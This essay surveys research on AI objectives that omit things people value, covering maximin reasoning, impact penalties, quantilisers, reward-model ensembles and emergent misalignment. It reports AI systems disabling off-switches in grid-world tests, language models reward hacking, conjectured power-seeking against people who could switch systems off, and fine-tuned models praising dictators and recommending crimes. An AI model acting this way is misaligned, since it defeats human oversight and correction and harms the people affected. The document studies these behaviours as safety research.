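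Aryal and colleagues list further limits. Their agents handle only small numbers of hypotheses and outcomes, and only decisions that don't affect later situations. The agents' regret also grows in proportion to time, unlike the regret in Kosoy's theorem.

### A known reward and unknown values

The biggest obstacle to using these results for unlisted goal dimensions is that they assume the learner already knows what is good. In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, the learner starts with the reward function and a list of possible outcomes, and is uncertain only about which outcomes its actions will produce. But a designer who has left out a dimension may predict exactly what a policy will do to a school and still not know everything that makes the result good or bad.

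The online discussion *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning?* considers getting around this by treating people's utility function as an unknown part of the environment. Murphy would then choose the most pessimistic utility function that still fits the evidence. The example with W works this way, because the worth of a unit is a fact about people's values and maximin assumes the worst case. The example also shows that a set can cover an unnamed dimension, as long as someone supplies the bound and the disturbances.

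The person who started the discussion asks whether such a system would try to learn what people value, since it might conclude that Murphy will make the answer as bad as possible whatever it does. With W at 20, this worry is justified. Option B guarantees 2 without further information. If the system could find out v before choosing, the worst answer would be −20, and it would again pick B and get 2. Asking does not raise the guarantee, so the system would not ask if doing so lowered its payoff even slightly. A Bayesian who thought v was equally likely to be −20 or 20 would expect 10 without asking and 16 with an answer, so it would give up as much as 6 to learn v.

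Asking can still help when different options are bad in different cases. Suppose v is either −20 or 20, and add an option that gains 10 on the proxy but moves the dimension one unit in the opposite direction from A. Without an answer, the system can guarantee at most 10, by tossing a coin between this option and A. With an answer, it can pick whichever option moves the dimension in the better direction and guarantee 30. A maximin system will therefore sometimes seek information about human values, but we can't rely on it to do so.

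A sceptical reply in the discussion raises the separate problem that a utility function that makes a worst-case reasoner behave well may look strange to people, because it has to compensate for the pessimism. For instance, a designer might believe W is 20 and still think A is a sensible risk. To make a maximin system choose A, she would have to tell it that W is below 6.7, which she believes is false. People would then find it harder to check what the system had learned about their values. The questioner answers that a system that has made good progress should have a utility function that makes sense to us, and the discussion doesn't settle the matter.

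Feedback is also a problem. Kosoy and Pathak's learner sees the outcome of every round and can calculate its reward, but people's reactions may carry no information about a dimension they have no concept of. A bound such as W could still restrain the system, but only because somebody chose it beforehand.

### Objectives that leave some options unranked

Another approach puts the imprecision into the objective itself. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. He suggests a partial order, which can leave two outcomes unranked without treating them as equal. Maximality produces such an order, since it ranks one option above another only if every distribution in the set agrees.

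His reasons come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. One of his examples uses four principles that each seem hard to deny:

1. Start with a population of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living doesn't make things worse.
2. If there are enough of these added people, giving everyone an equal life that is slightly better than theirs is at least as good.
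3. Making everyone in that equal population slightly happier is better still.
4. But some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.

Each of the first three steps leads to an option at least as good as the one before, and one of them leads to a strictly better option. But the fourth principle implies that the starting option is at least as good as the final one. The ranking therefore forms a cycle, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four principles.

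Eckersley proves that a partial order can avoid the cycle only by leaving at least two of the comparisons undecided. If only one were undecided, the other three would settle it by transitivity. He also considers an objective that gives each comparison a probability. In a cycle of n steps, such an objective must violate at least one principle with a probability of 1/n or more, which is 25 per cent in this example.

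These theorems are about conflicts between things people already know they care about. A partial order could also leave options unranked where an unlisted dimension might matter, but the designer would first need to know which comparisons those are. In the example with W at 20, the order leaves A and B unranked only because someone chose 20.

Eckersley hopes that uncertain objectives will also make powerful systems more tolerant. He conjectures, without proof, that systems with certain, open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, whereas systems with uncertain objectives will not, unless others threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception is broad, because a person who can switch a system off threatens almost any objective the system might have.

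### Paralysis and pessimism

Eckersley acknowledges that an agent using an incomplete ranking is "left torn and unable to act" when the ranking doesn't determine which option is best. He lists several possible responses, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option and treating all the unranked options as equally good, but he thinks none of them is ideal. Partly for this reason, he finds probabilities over rankings more flexible. They would allow a system to act when one option is sufficiently likely to be best and to ask for supervision otherwise.

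*Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), which argues against always having precise beliefs, notes that people who accept imprecision may be clueless about how their decisions affect the distant future. If nearly all actions have some unknown effect on something important, maximality may rule out almost none of them.

With W at 50, however, maximality permits A and B as well as doing nothing, so the difficulty is that it rules out too little. A designer can add a second rule to choose among the permitted options, such as minimising the largest possible regret. If W is 20, A can fall short of the best option by at most 12, when v is −20, while B can fall short by 24, when v is 20. This rule therefore picks A, and does so until W reaches 160. Maximin would pick B with W at 20 and doing nothing with W at 50. The choice of second rule can therefore matter as much as the credal set, and the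 set doesn't help the designer make that choice.

Treating unranked options as equally good causes trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it improves slightly, but someone who can't compare them may still be unable to compare them after the improvement. With W at 20, raising A's proxy gain from 10 to 11 leaves it unranked against B. A system that swaps freely between unranked options could give up the improved A for B and then B for the original A. Maximality permits each swap, but together they lose one point of proxy gain for certain. To avoid this, the system has to remember its earlier choices or commit to a plan for the whole sequence.

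Maximin avoids indecision, but it has been criticized as too pessimistic. A participant in the discussion of value learning says that he doesn't normally expect everything outside his control to turn out as badly as possible, since chance brings good luck as well as bad. Diffractor and Kosoy reply that the worst case is only a floor, and that a system will do better when it doesn't face an adversary. This is true, but the system also chooses its actions by their worst case. In Aryal and colleagues' safe worlds, which had no adversary, the infra-Bayesian agent still gave up most of the reward it could have earned.

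The same participant describes a case where pessimism misleads. He thinks of Murphy as something like the tendency of things to fall into disorder, which usually makes a valuable situation worse. But some situations are already worse than disorder. A minefield left over from a war is more dangerous than bare wasteland, and someone who scores below 20 per cent on a quiz with five choices per question would do better by guessing. If an unlisted dimension is already in a terrible state, disturbing it is more likely to help than to harm, but a system that treats every disturbance as a threat will leave it alone.

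## What can a designer do without naming the missing dimension?

A worst-case rule protects an unlisted dimension only if someone supplies a bound on what that dimension could be worth. Other remedies require different information, ranging from a measurement of every dimension to a vague sense that things are getting worse. A remedy is more useful to a designer when it requires her to know less about the missing dimension.

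### Holding the omitted attributes still

After their theorems about loss, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose several ways to avoid it. In the simplest, the system must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, and its proxy is true utility with those starting levels filled in. They show in Proposition 2 that the proxy then equals true utility in every state the system can reach, so raising the proxy also raises true utility.

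In the content recommender, diversity and well-being would have to stay at 6, so the system could raise revenue and engagement quality to only 3.74 each. True utility would rise from 16 to 19.48 and stay there, instead of ending at 14.14.

The proof takes one line because the restriction assumes that the system can determine the level of every attribute people care about, including those missing from its proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is fundamentally difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

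### Changing the proxy along the way

They also consider letting a person step in at regular intervals to see how the world has changed and then give the system a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, the most she can guarantee is a gain of zero, which she gets by switching the system off immediately (Proposition 3). The system could improve the proxy by raising revenue at a tiny rate ε while lowering diversity at a rate of 1/ε. However soon she steps in, a small enough ε leaves her worse off.

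Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise the proxy and doesn't waste the resources it frees. In Theorem 3, the designer then ranks the attributes by sensitivity, the extra true utility from putting one more small unit of resources into each, and includes the J most sensitive ones in the proxy. Close to the current state, any rise in this proxy also raises true utility, because resources move to where they do more good.

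Proposition 4 covers a sequence of such steps. At each interval, the designer recalculates the sensitivities and updates the proxy. True utility keeps rising as long as the system moves slowly enough to stay within the safe neighbourhood between checks.

In the recommender, revenue and engagement quality start with a sensitivity of 0.25 each, compared with 0.08 each for diversity and well-being. The original proxy is therefore the right one from the start until all four attributes reach 5, when their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop. If the proxy could include only one attribute, the theorem would guarantee nothing even at the start, because revenue and engagement quality tie for the highest sensitivity.

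Proposition 5 combines both remedies. The proxy contains only two attributes, the most and the least sensitive, the system holds all the others fixed, and the designer picks a new pair at each interval. True utility then converges to its highest feasible value. The table shows this for the recommender, with the system finishing each step before the next begins.

| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
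|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue, diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement quality, well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Revenue, well-being | 5 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 5 | 19.95 |
| Engagement quality, diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

No proxy in the table has more than two attributes, but each of the four attributes appears in at least one proxy. An attribute that nobody has conceived of would not appear in any of them.

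### Stopping when things get worse

Neth objects that these remedies require measurements that people use a proxy because they lack. Any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, so the designer must be able to measure them all. She must also measure true utility to find the sensitivities. And she has to hold the remaining attributes fixed, which is hard if she can't measure them.

The objection is decisive for dimensions that nobody can measure or conceive of, but less so for dimensions the designer left out to save effort. For example, a company might afford a full audit of its recommender every few months but not every day, and it could run the system on a cheap proxy between audits.

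Neth also considers a remedy that doesn't require knowing what people value: making sure that the system obeys the axioms of rational choice. The system would then maximise some utility function, but the axioms don't determine which one, so it could still kill everyone even if it obeyed them perfectly.

His own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", is to build the best proxy available, optimise it until true utility starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. The designer needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much or in which dimension. In the recommender, she would stop close to 20. The rule doesn't guarantee that she will reach the best state or even gain anything, since true utility might fall from the first step.

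This rule suits dimensions that people can sense but not describe, such as whatever felt off to OpenAI's expert testers about the GPT-4o update.

Neth lists several ways the rule can fail. The effects of optimisation may show up late. If the recommender's designer learned that true utility had fallen from 20 to 16 only once the proxy had reached its maximum, true utility would by then be 14.14. A flood or a hostile rival might also lower true utility while the system was doing good, so she would need to work out the cause before stopping it. Even if she knows the cause, legal or institutional obligations may keep the system running. The system also has to let people switch it off, which Neth considers an easier problem than finding the best proxy for every state. Finally, no one will notice the missing dimension getting worse if people cannot perceive it.

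### Stopping before anyone sees harm

Neth compares his rule to early stopping, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Early stopping means ending optimisation before the proxy reaches its maximum. Choosing when to stop is difficult if nobody can observe true utility.

Suppose, as a simple case, that true utility and the proxy are both weighted sums, and the designer knows that the directions in which they rise fastest are at most θ degrees apart. Then any step less than 90 − θ degrees from the direction in which the proxy rises fastest will raise true utility.

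In the world of happiness and beauty, true utility is x + y and the proxy is x, so the angle between them is 45 degrees. From (3, 3), the system first raises happiness without changing beauty, until it runs out of resources at about (3.58, 3), where true utility is 6.58. After that, it can gain happiness only by giving up beauty, which means moving at 56 degrees to the proxy's direction. This is over the limit, so the designer stops the system at that point. If it had continued, true utility would have fallen to 4.25.

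She can apply this rule without knowing what beauty is, but she needs to know how much it could count. If true utility were x + 3y, the angle would be about 72 degrees and the limit about 18 degrees. If she can't rule out an angle of 90 degrees, no step is certain to help. A designer who hasn't conceived of the missing dimension has no better basis for choosing this angle than for choosing the bound W.

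Recent work on language models looks for warning signs in the model itself. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to compress each answer into an internal code that keeps what is relevant to people's preferences and filters out the rest. A monitor measures how far the codes of new answers lie from the usual ones, and developers can stop training when there are too many outliers. This could catch answers that are unusual in ways that affect ratings. But if the ratings never reflected some dimension, the compression would tend to filter it out as irrelevant.

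Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the direction of a model's parameter updates shifts much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, restricting training to directions taken from a clean reference delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved task performance. However, the method needs a clean reference, and someone has to recognise the shortcuts to know that a run is clean.

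### Penalising change of any kind

If the recommender's designer knew about the other three attributes but had not conceived of well-being, she could still reach a true utility of 19.86 provided that well-being stayed at 6, but only 17.3 if the system were free to reduce it to zero. Nearly all the benefit of knowing about well-being therefore comes from keeping it where it is. This is why impact measures, which penalise a system for changing the world in general, are attractive.

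Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the system the objective

U = u − μR,

where u is an ordinary goal with a maximum value, R measures the system's impact and μ sets the size of the penalty. They measure impact against a world in which nobody ever switched the system on. In one version, the designer lists millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference the system makes to the probability of any combination of these facts.

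The listed facts don't have to matter to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a system can't seize much power without changing some of them, which would protect unlisted dimensions from large upheavals. But a system could gradually degrade a dimension unrelated to the listed facts without a penalty.

The penalty also has to be the right size. In the earlier three-option example, A gained 10 on the proxy and disturbed an unlisted dimension by 1 unit, while B gained 4 and disturbed it by 0.1 units. With a penalty of μ per unit, A scores 10 − μ and B scores 4 − 0.1μ. These are the lower expectations under maximin with μ in place of W, so choosing the penalty is as hard as choosing the bound.

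A designer could start with a very large μ, so that the system does nothing, and reduce it until the system becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that she might take a million steps through the range where nothing happens, then jump past the safe range into danger with the next step. This could happen with the three options. The system switches to B once μ falls below 40, but if B isn't available, it does nothing until μ falls below 10 and then goes straight to A.

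One proposed way to get a large benefit from low-impact systems is to divide a task between them. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and a laser can deflect it. One system calculates the horizontal aim and another the vertical aim, and each system's objective counts only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying one correct coordinate has little impact. Since both systems are in fact on, the laser hits. Impacts can also combine in ways that harm people, since many systems that each have a low impact may together have a large one.

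### Protecting the ability to change course

*Attainable utility preservation* penalises changes in what the system could achieve if it had other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the system a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the system estimates how much reward it could collect in future if it took a given action now, and how much if it did nothing now. The penalty adds up the differences:

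penalty = λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(nothing).

Here Qᵢ is the future reward available under the extra function i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase, for example, changes the reward available under every function that depends on the vase. The true reward doesn't have to be among these functions. Turner and colleagues expect that actions that preserve the ability to pursue many random goals will usually preserve the ability to pursue the right one.

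They tested this in five small grid worlds. The table compares an ordinary learner, two versions of the method, and relative reachability, an earlier penalty for making states of the world harder to reach.

| What the system should avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, planning ahead | Attainable utility, no planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
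| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the crate test, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. This is encouraging for dimensions the designer hasn't listed, because nobody had specified that crates matter.

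The version without planning fails the off-switch test because it looks only one step ahead. If the system does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second. With the study's settings, the future reward from staying on is worth 250 if the system disables the switch now and 249 if it waits a step, so the penalty is based on a difference of 1. A system that plans ahead compares disabling the switch with never disabling it, which makes the difference close to 250. The strength of the penalty, λ, is a problem here too, because reaching the goal ends the task and all future reward. When λ is above 1, the system never reaches the goal.

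A follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), found that a single random reward function was enough to avoid many side effects in a more complicated simulated world.

As *Be Considerate* (2021) notes, the method measures changes in the system's own abilities. If a head teacher cancels drama for a year but could bring it back at any time, her abilities hardly change, although the pupils have lost a year of drama. The method keeps mistakes correctable, but someone still has to notice them. The random goals also depend only on states the system can tell apart, so the method doesn't penalize damage that is missing from the system's description of the world.

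This dependence on states is a practical obstacle for advanced systems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are difficult to apply to such systems, which work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe completely. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the comparison with doing nothing but penalises only changes for the worse. That avoids discouraging improvements, but Turner and colleagues found that a version of their method that counted only decreases in what a system can achieve failed the off-switch test, because avoiding shutdown increases what it can achieve.

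Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this literature uses its baseline to measure change, not to judge outcomes. By that measure, a system that stands by during a preventable disaster has no impact.

Grid worlds have recently come back into use for testing language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses them to produce reward hacking on demand, and concludes that the hacking is a structural consequence of having capable models optimise proxies. It suggests that standard fixes to how a system explores and assigns credit may not be enough. Impact penalties work differently, so they could still help.

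### Choosing from ordinary behaviour

A quantiliser limits how hard a system optimises. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the plans that competent employees would propose. The system ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

This can make any particular plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. For any cost that is never negative,

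expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The bound applies even to kinds of harm nobody has thought of, so all the designer needs to know about the missing dimension is that ordinary behaviour rarely harms it.

Suppose one employee plan in a million would destroy something irreplaceable that the proxy omits, and these plans happen to get the highest proxy scores. A system that maximises the proxy will choose one of them. With q at 1 per cent, a quantiliser has a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 of doing so in each decision. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, its choices score on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Reducing q to 0.01 per cent raises this average to 4.0, but also raises the maximum risk to 1 in 100.

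Small risks add up when a system makes many decisions. If each decision carries a 1 in 10,000 risk, a system that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one such disaster, compared with 1 per cent for the employees. A quantiliser also inherits the faults of its base distribution. If ordinary plans already damage the missing dimension a little, the bound allows the system to do up to 1/q times as much damage.

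Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, because choosing the best of n answers makes any given answer at most n times as likely. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a penalty for answers that are atypical of the model, on the grounds that a reward model is reliable only for typical ones. The penalty should help with strange answers that exploit the reward model, but it doesn't protect against ordinary answers that harm something the reward model never learned about.

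### Looking for disagreement

Developers can also train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for a single answer, on a scale from 1 to 20, typically had a standard deviation of about 2. The gap between two answers' scores varied less from model to model, especially on reasoning questions.

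Banerjee and colleagues use this variation to make a system rely less on uncertain scores. In a simulated choice between three options, a system that ignored uncertainty ended up worse than its starting point 39 per cent of the time, compared with 0.15 per cent for one that accounted for it.

Their theory assumes that the models' errors average out to zero around the true reward, but errors from an omission shared by all the models don't. In the earlier school example, parents cared only about pupils' behaviour, and the system modelled only test scores and facilities. Suppose ten such systems each learn from 100 different ratings. They predict that paying for facilities by cutting break-time staff will raise ratings by about 1.2, and even the most pessimistic of the ten will typically predict a rise of about 0.95. Ratings actually fall by 2, so neither averaging the predictions nor using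 the lowest one reveals the problem.

The title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also says that ensembles reduce the problem, but that they don't directly address the way reward models generalise wrongly. Ensembles would probably catch more omissions if their members learned from different people. A model trained on the views of pupils, who see what happens at break time, might disagree with the other nine.

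### Asking people for the missing feature

Bobu and colleagues' robot arm could detect when none of its features explained a person's correction. In their later work, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a person teaches the robot the missing feature by guiding the arm from positions where the feature is strong to positions where it is weak, for example from close to her body to far from it. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to its objective. In tests, rewards learned this way generalised better than rewards learned from demonstrations of the whole task.

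The designer has to recognise more and less of the feature, but she doesn't have to name or define it, so the method suits someone who can recognise a bad outcome but can't put into words what makes it bad. It can't help with a dimension that nobody would recognise, and it is easier to use for a cup on a table than for academic freedom in a school.

*IR³* (2026) looks for features in a trained language model instead. It reconstructs the reward that the model appears to follow and separates features that reflect intended behaviour from those that exploit flaws in the training objective. Developers can then retrain the model without the exploitative features, penalise them or limit them. This method could reveal a feature that the designer didn't know the system was pursuing. But someone has to judge which features are exploitative, and that is hard for a feature that no human has a concept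 of.

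## Do capable systems have more goal dimensions than humans, or fewer?

People disagree about how many goals a very capable system will have, which matters to a designer searching a trained system for goals she never intended. Some predict that it will pursue a single goal at the expense of everything else. Others expect a large collection of strange drives, and a few doubt that it will have stable goals at all.

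### What counts as one dimension

A system whose utility is the sum of 1,000 features of the world has 1,000 goal dimensions, one for each feature. But the system will always trade a unit of one feature for a unit of any other, so an observer who knows the total can predict every choice it makes. The mix of changes that raises its utility fastest is the same whatever state the world is in, so its utility points in only one direction even though it depends on 1,000 features.

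If the system instead adds up the square roots of the features, an extra unit adds most to the total when it goes to the feature the system has least of, so the best mix of changes depends on how much of each feature there already is. Counting features gives 1,000 for both systems, while counting independent directions gives 1 for the plain sum and 1,000 for the sum of square roots.

The number of goal dimensions that a system or a human has depends on the observer's vocabulary. Exam results can count as one dimension, or as three if maths, reading and science are listed separately. If "how much the system likes the outcome" were allowed as a feature, every system would have only one dimension. A fair comparison between a system and humans therefore needs a single vocabulary for both, which may not exist if the system uses concepts that humans lack.

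A simple count of goal dimensions also treats trivial and important features alike. Suppose a system puts a weight of 90 on one feature and 0.1 on each of 100 others. The participation ratio, a common measure of the effective number of components, divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 10,000/8,101, or about 1.2, although the system has 101 goal dimensions. The other 100 may still matter, because even a small weight can keep a dimension from falling to its lower bound.

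A widely used survey of cultural values turns the answers to 24 questions into six dimensions, such as individualism and avoidance of uncertainty, but six is not an estimate of how many things people care about. The survey is designed to find differences between countries, so it would leave out things that people everywhere want, such as breathable air. Even those six dimensions don't reduce easily to fewer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) grouped 65 countries using only some of the six. When they used very few, the groups matched those based on all six hardly better than chance.

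### A single goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the best-known example of a system with one goal. In the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's version, the owner of a paperclip company asks a powerful system to make as many paperclips as possible, and the system overthrows human governments and covers the Earth with paperclip factories.

One reason to expect capable systems to behave as if they were maximising a single utility function is that inconsistent preferences lead to losses. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start. Training, competition or the system's own reflection might remove such cycles, and a system without them behaves this way if it also meets a few further conditions.

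However, a single utility function can include many goal dimensions. Someone who trades off health, friendship and music at consistent rates is just as coherent as the paperclip system. Pressure towards coherence is therefore a reason to expect consistent trade-offs, but not any particular number of goal dimensions.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer and presenting each pair in both orders. To summarise the answers, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of picking x over y was as close as possible to

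Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the formula predicts that the model will pick the first 84 per cent of the time.

This summary fitted larger models better. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their prizes, and the largest picked their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time in open-ended questions. More capable models had more similar rankings, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data.

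These results support the idea that a model has a single ranking of outcomes, but not that it has a single goal. The method assigns each outcome one number, so the same ranking of 500 outcomes could depend on one feature or on hundreds. The researchers also used a simple linear readout to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. This helps locate where a model represents total utility, but doesn't identify what contributes to it.

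Some of the comparisons point to particular dimensions. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If so, its ranking depends on the nationality of the people saved, which its developers presumably didn't intend.

### Do these preferences affect anything else?

Khan and colleagues suspected that the ranking of nationalities came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales, one with a neutral option and one without. The model favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when it had one.

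It isn't obvious which answer to believe. A forced choice can make a very slight leaning look like a firm ranking. But Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that direct questions may elicit denials of such preferences, so the neutral answer could simply be a product of training. Evidence from other kinds of behaviour would help decide between the two.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when it could bring about outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models and got rankings that correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.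 The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other language models compared the work without seeing the promises. The table also shows the results of varying other parts of the prompt.

| Prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
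| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises no outcome | 40.5% |

The result for high-ranked outcomes is indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility didn't change this, and even promising to save 1,000 lives didn't lead to better work than promising nothing. The other rows show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference.

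Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by forced choice needn't act as motives. That seems right for effort on writing tasks, but a system's goals could show up in other behavior. They cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model might also give little weight to a sponsor who exists only in a prompt. The study also didn't include the most capable models available.

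If a goal dimension is a feature an observer needs to predict what a system does, a system's goal dimensions can differ between activities. For example, an observer may need to consider nationality to predict GPT-4o's forced choices but not its essays. A count of dimensions based on one kind of test may therefore be wrong for another.

Models can also rank options consistently but be inconsistent about how much more one is worth than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) examined judgements that models make on a person's behalf. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could accurately represent the models' answers. These are estimates of someone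 else's preferences, so they don't reveal the models' own goals, but they are a reason not to infer fixed rates of exchange from a consistent ranking.

### A tangle of strange drives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect an AI system to have many goals instead of one. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* reconstructs their argument as follows. Training rewards behaviour, and many different drives can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so a system will end up with a complicated mix of drives that no human shares. People would consider the world it most prefers worthless, and a superintelligent system could create that world.

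Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but didn't give them genetic success as a goal. Carlsmith thinks the comparison is misleading in one important way. Evolution couldn't have made people care about genetic fitness itself, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape their goals. Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks having the concept early makes honesty more likely to play a part in the model's motives.

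He also says that most of the bad behaviour he knew of involved goals that people can recognise, such as completing a task, being helpful, playing a character or avoiding shutdown. He had not seen an especially worrying case of a system going rogue to pursue something truly strange. He complains that pessimists count bad surprises as evidence but ignore the many times models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

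This is only moderate evidence against unrecognised goals. If a system has a drive that no one has a concept for, observers are likely to describe its effects as mistakes or attribute them to a more familiar motive. Carlsmith notes a similar problem with research on models' internal activity, which often finds human-like concepts partly because researchers can identify them. He finds it quite plausible that a better understanding of current systems would reveal very strange motives.

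His main reply is that safety doesn't require a system to share all human goals. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people or seize power, whatever other goals they have. Image classifiers judge pictures differently from people and can be fooled by doctored images that wouldn't fool a person, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, a system with hundreds of unknown goal dimensions could be safe if it refused to deceive people or seize power in every dangerous situation it actually met.

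The refusals can't be just another term that other goals can outweigh. Carlsmith admits that a system with any long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover, and that strange motives make it harder to predict how refusals will apply in new cases. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down opportunities for power is extremely dangerous, although he is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that it would fail.

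### A few internal directions

Experiments on emergent misalignment may seem to support the view that capable systems have few goal dimensions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. GPT-4o gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the insecure code as material for a security course.

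Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of this misalignment in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the activity down into simpler features, each corresponding to a direction in it. From the 2.1 million features it found, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, then strengthened each one in the original model. Ten had the most control over misbehaviour, and the most powerful was active when the model portrayed toxic characters. Strengthening that feature made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models.

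Ten directions that steer behaviour can't be counted as ten goal dimensions. After GPT-4o was trained on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. The same kind of training also affected its answers about health, politics and power. An internal direction with such wide effects seems more like a choice of character than a goal, and a character from human writing can care about any number of things. The figure of 2.1 million isn't a count of goals either, because a model has to represent many features of the world that it doesn't pursue.

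Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found such directions before any bad training. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answers twice, describing the speaker once as reckless and once as cautious, and compared the model's internal activity in the two cases. For each of four subjects, he kept the four directions, out of 5,120, that best captured the difference. The sets for different subjects overlapped by 51 per cent on average, compared with 0.08 per cent for random directions. Removing the directions from the model's activity throughout further training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent.

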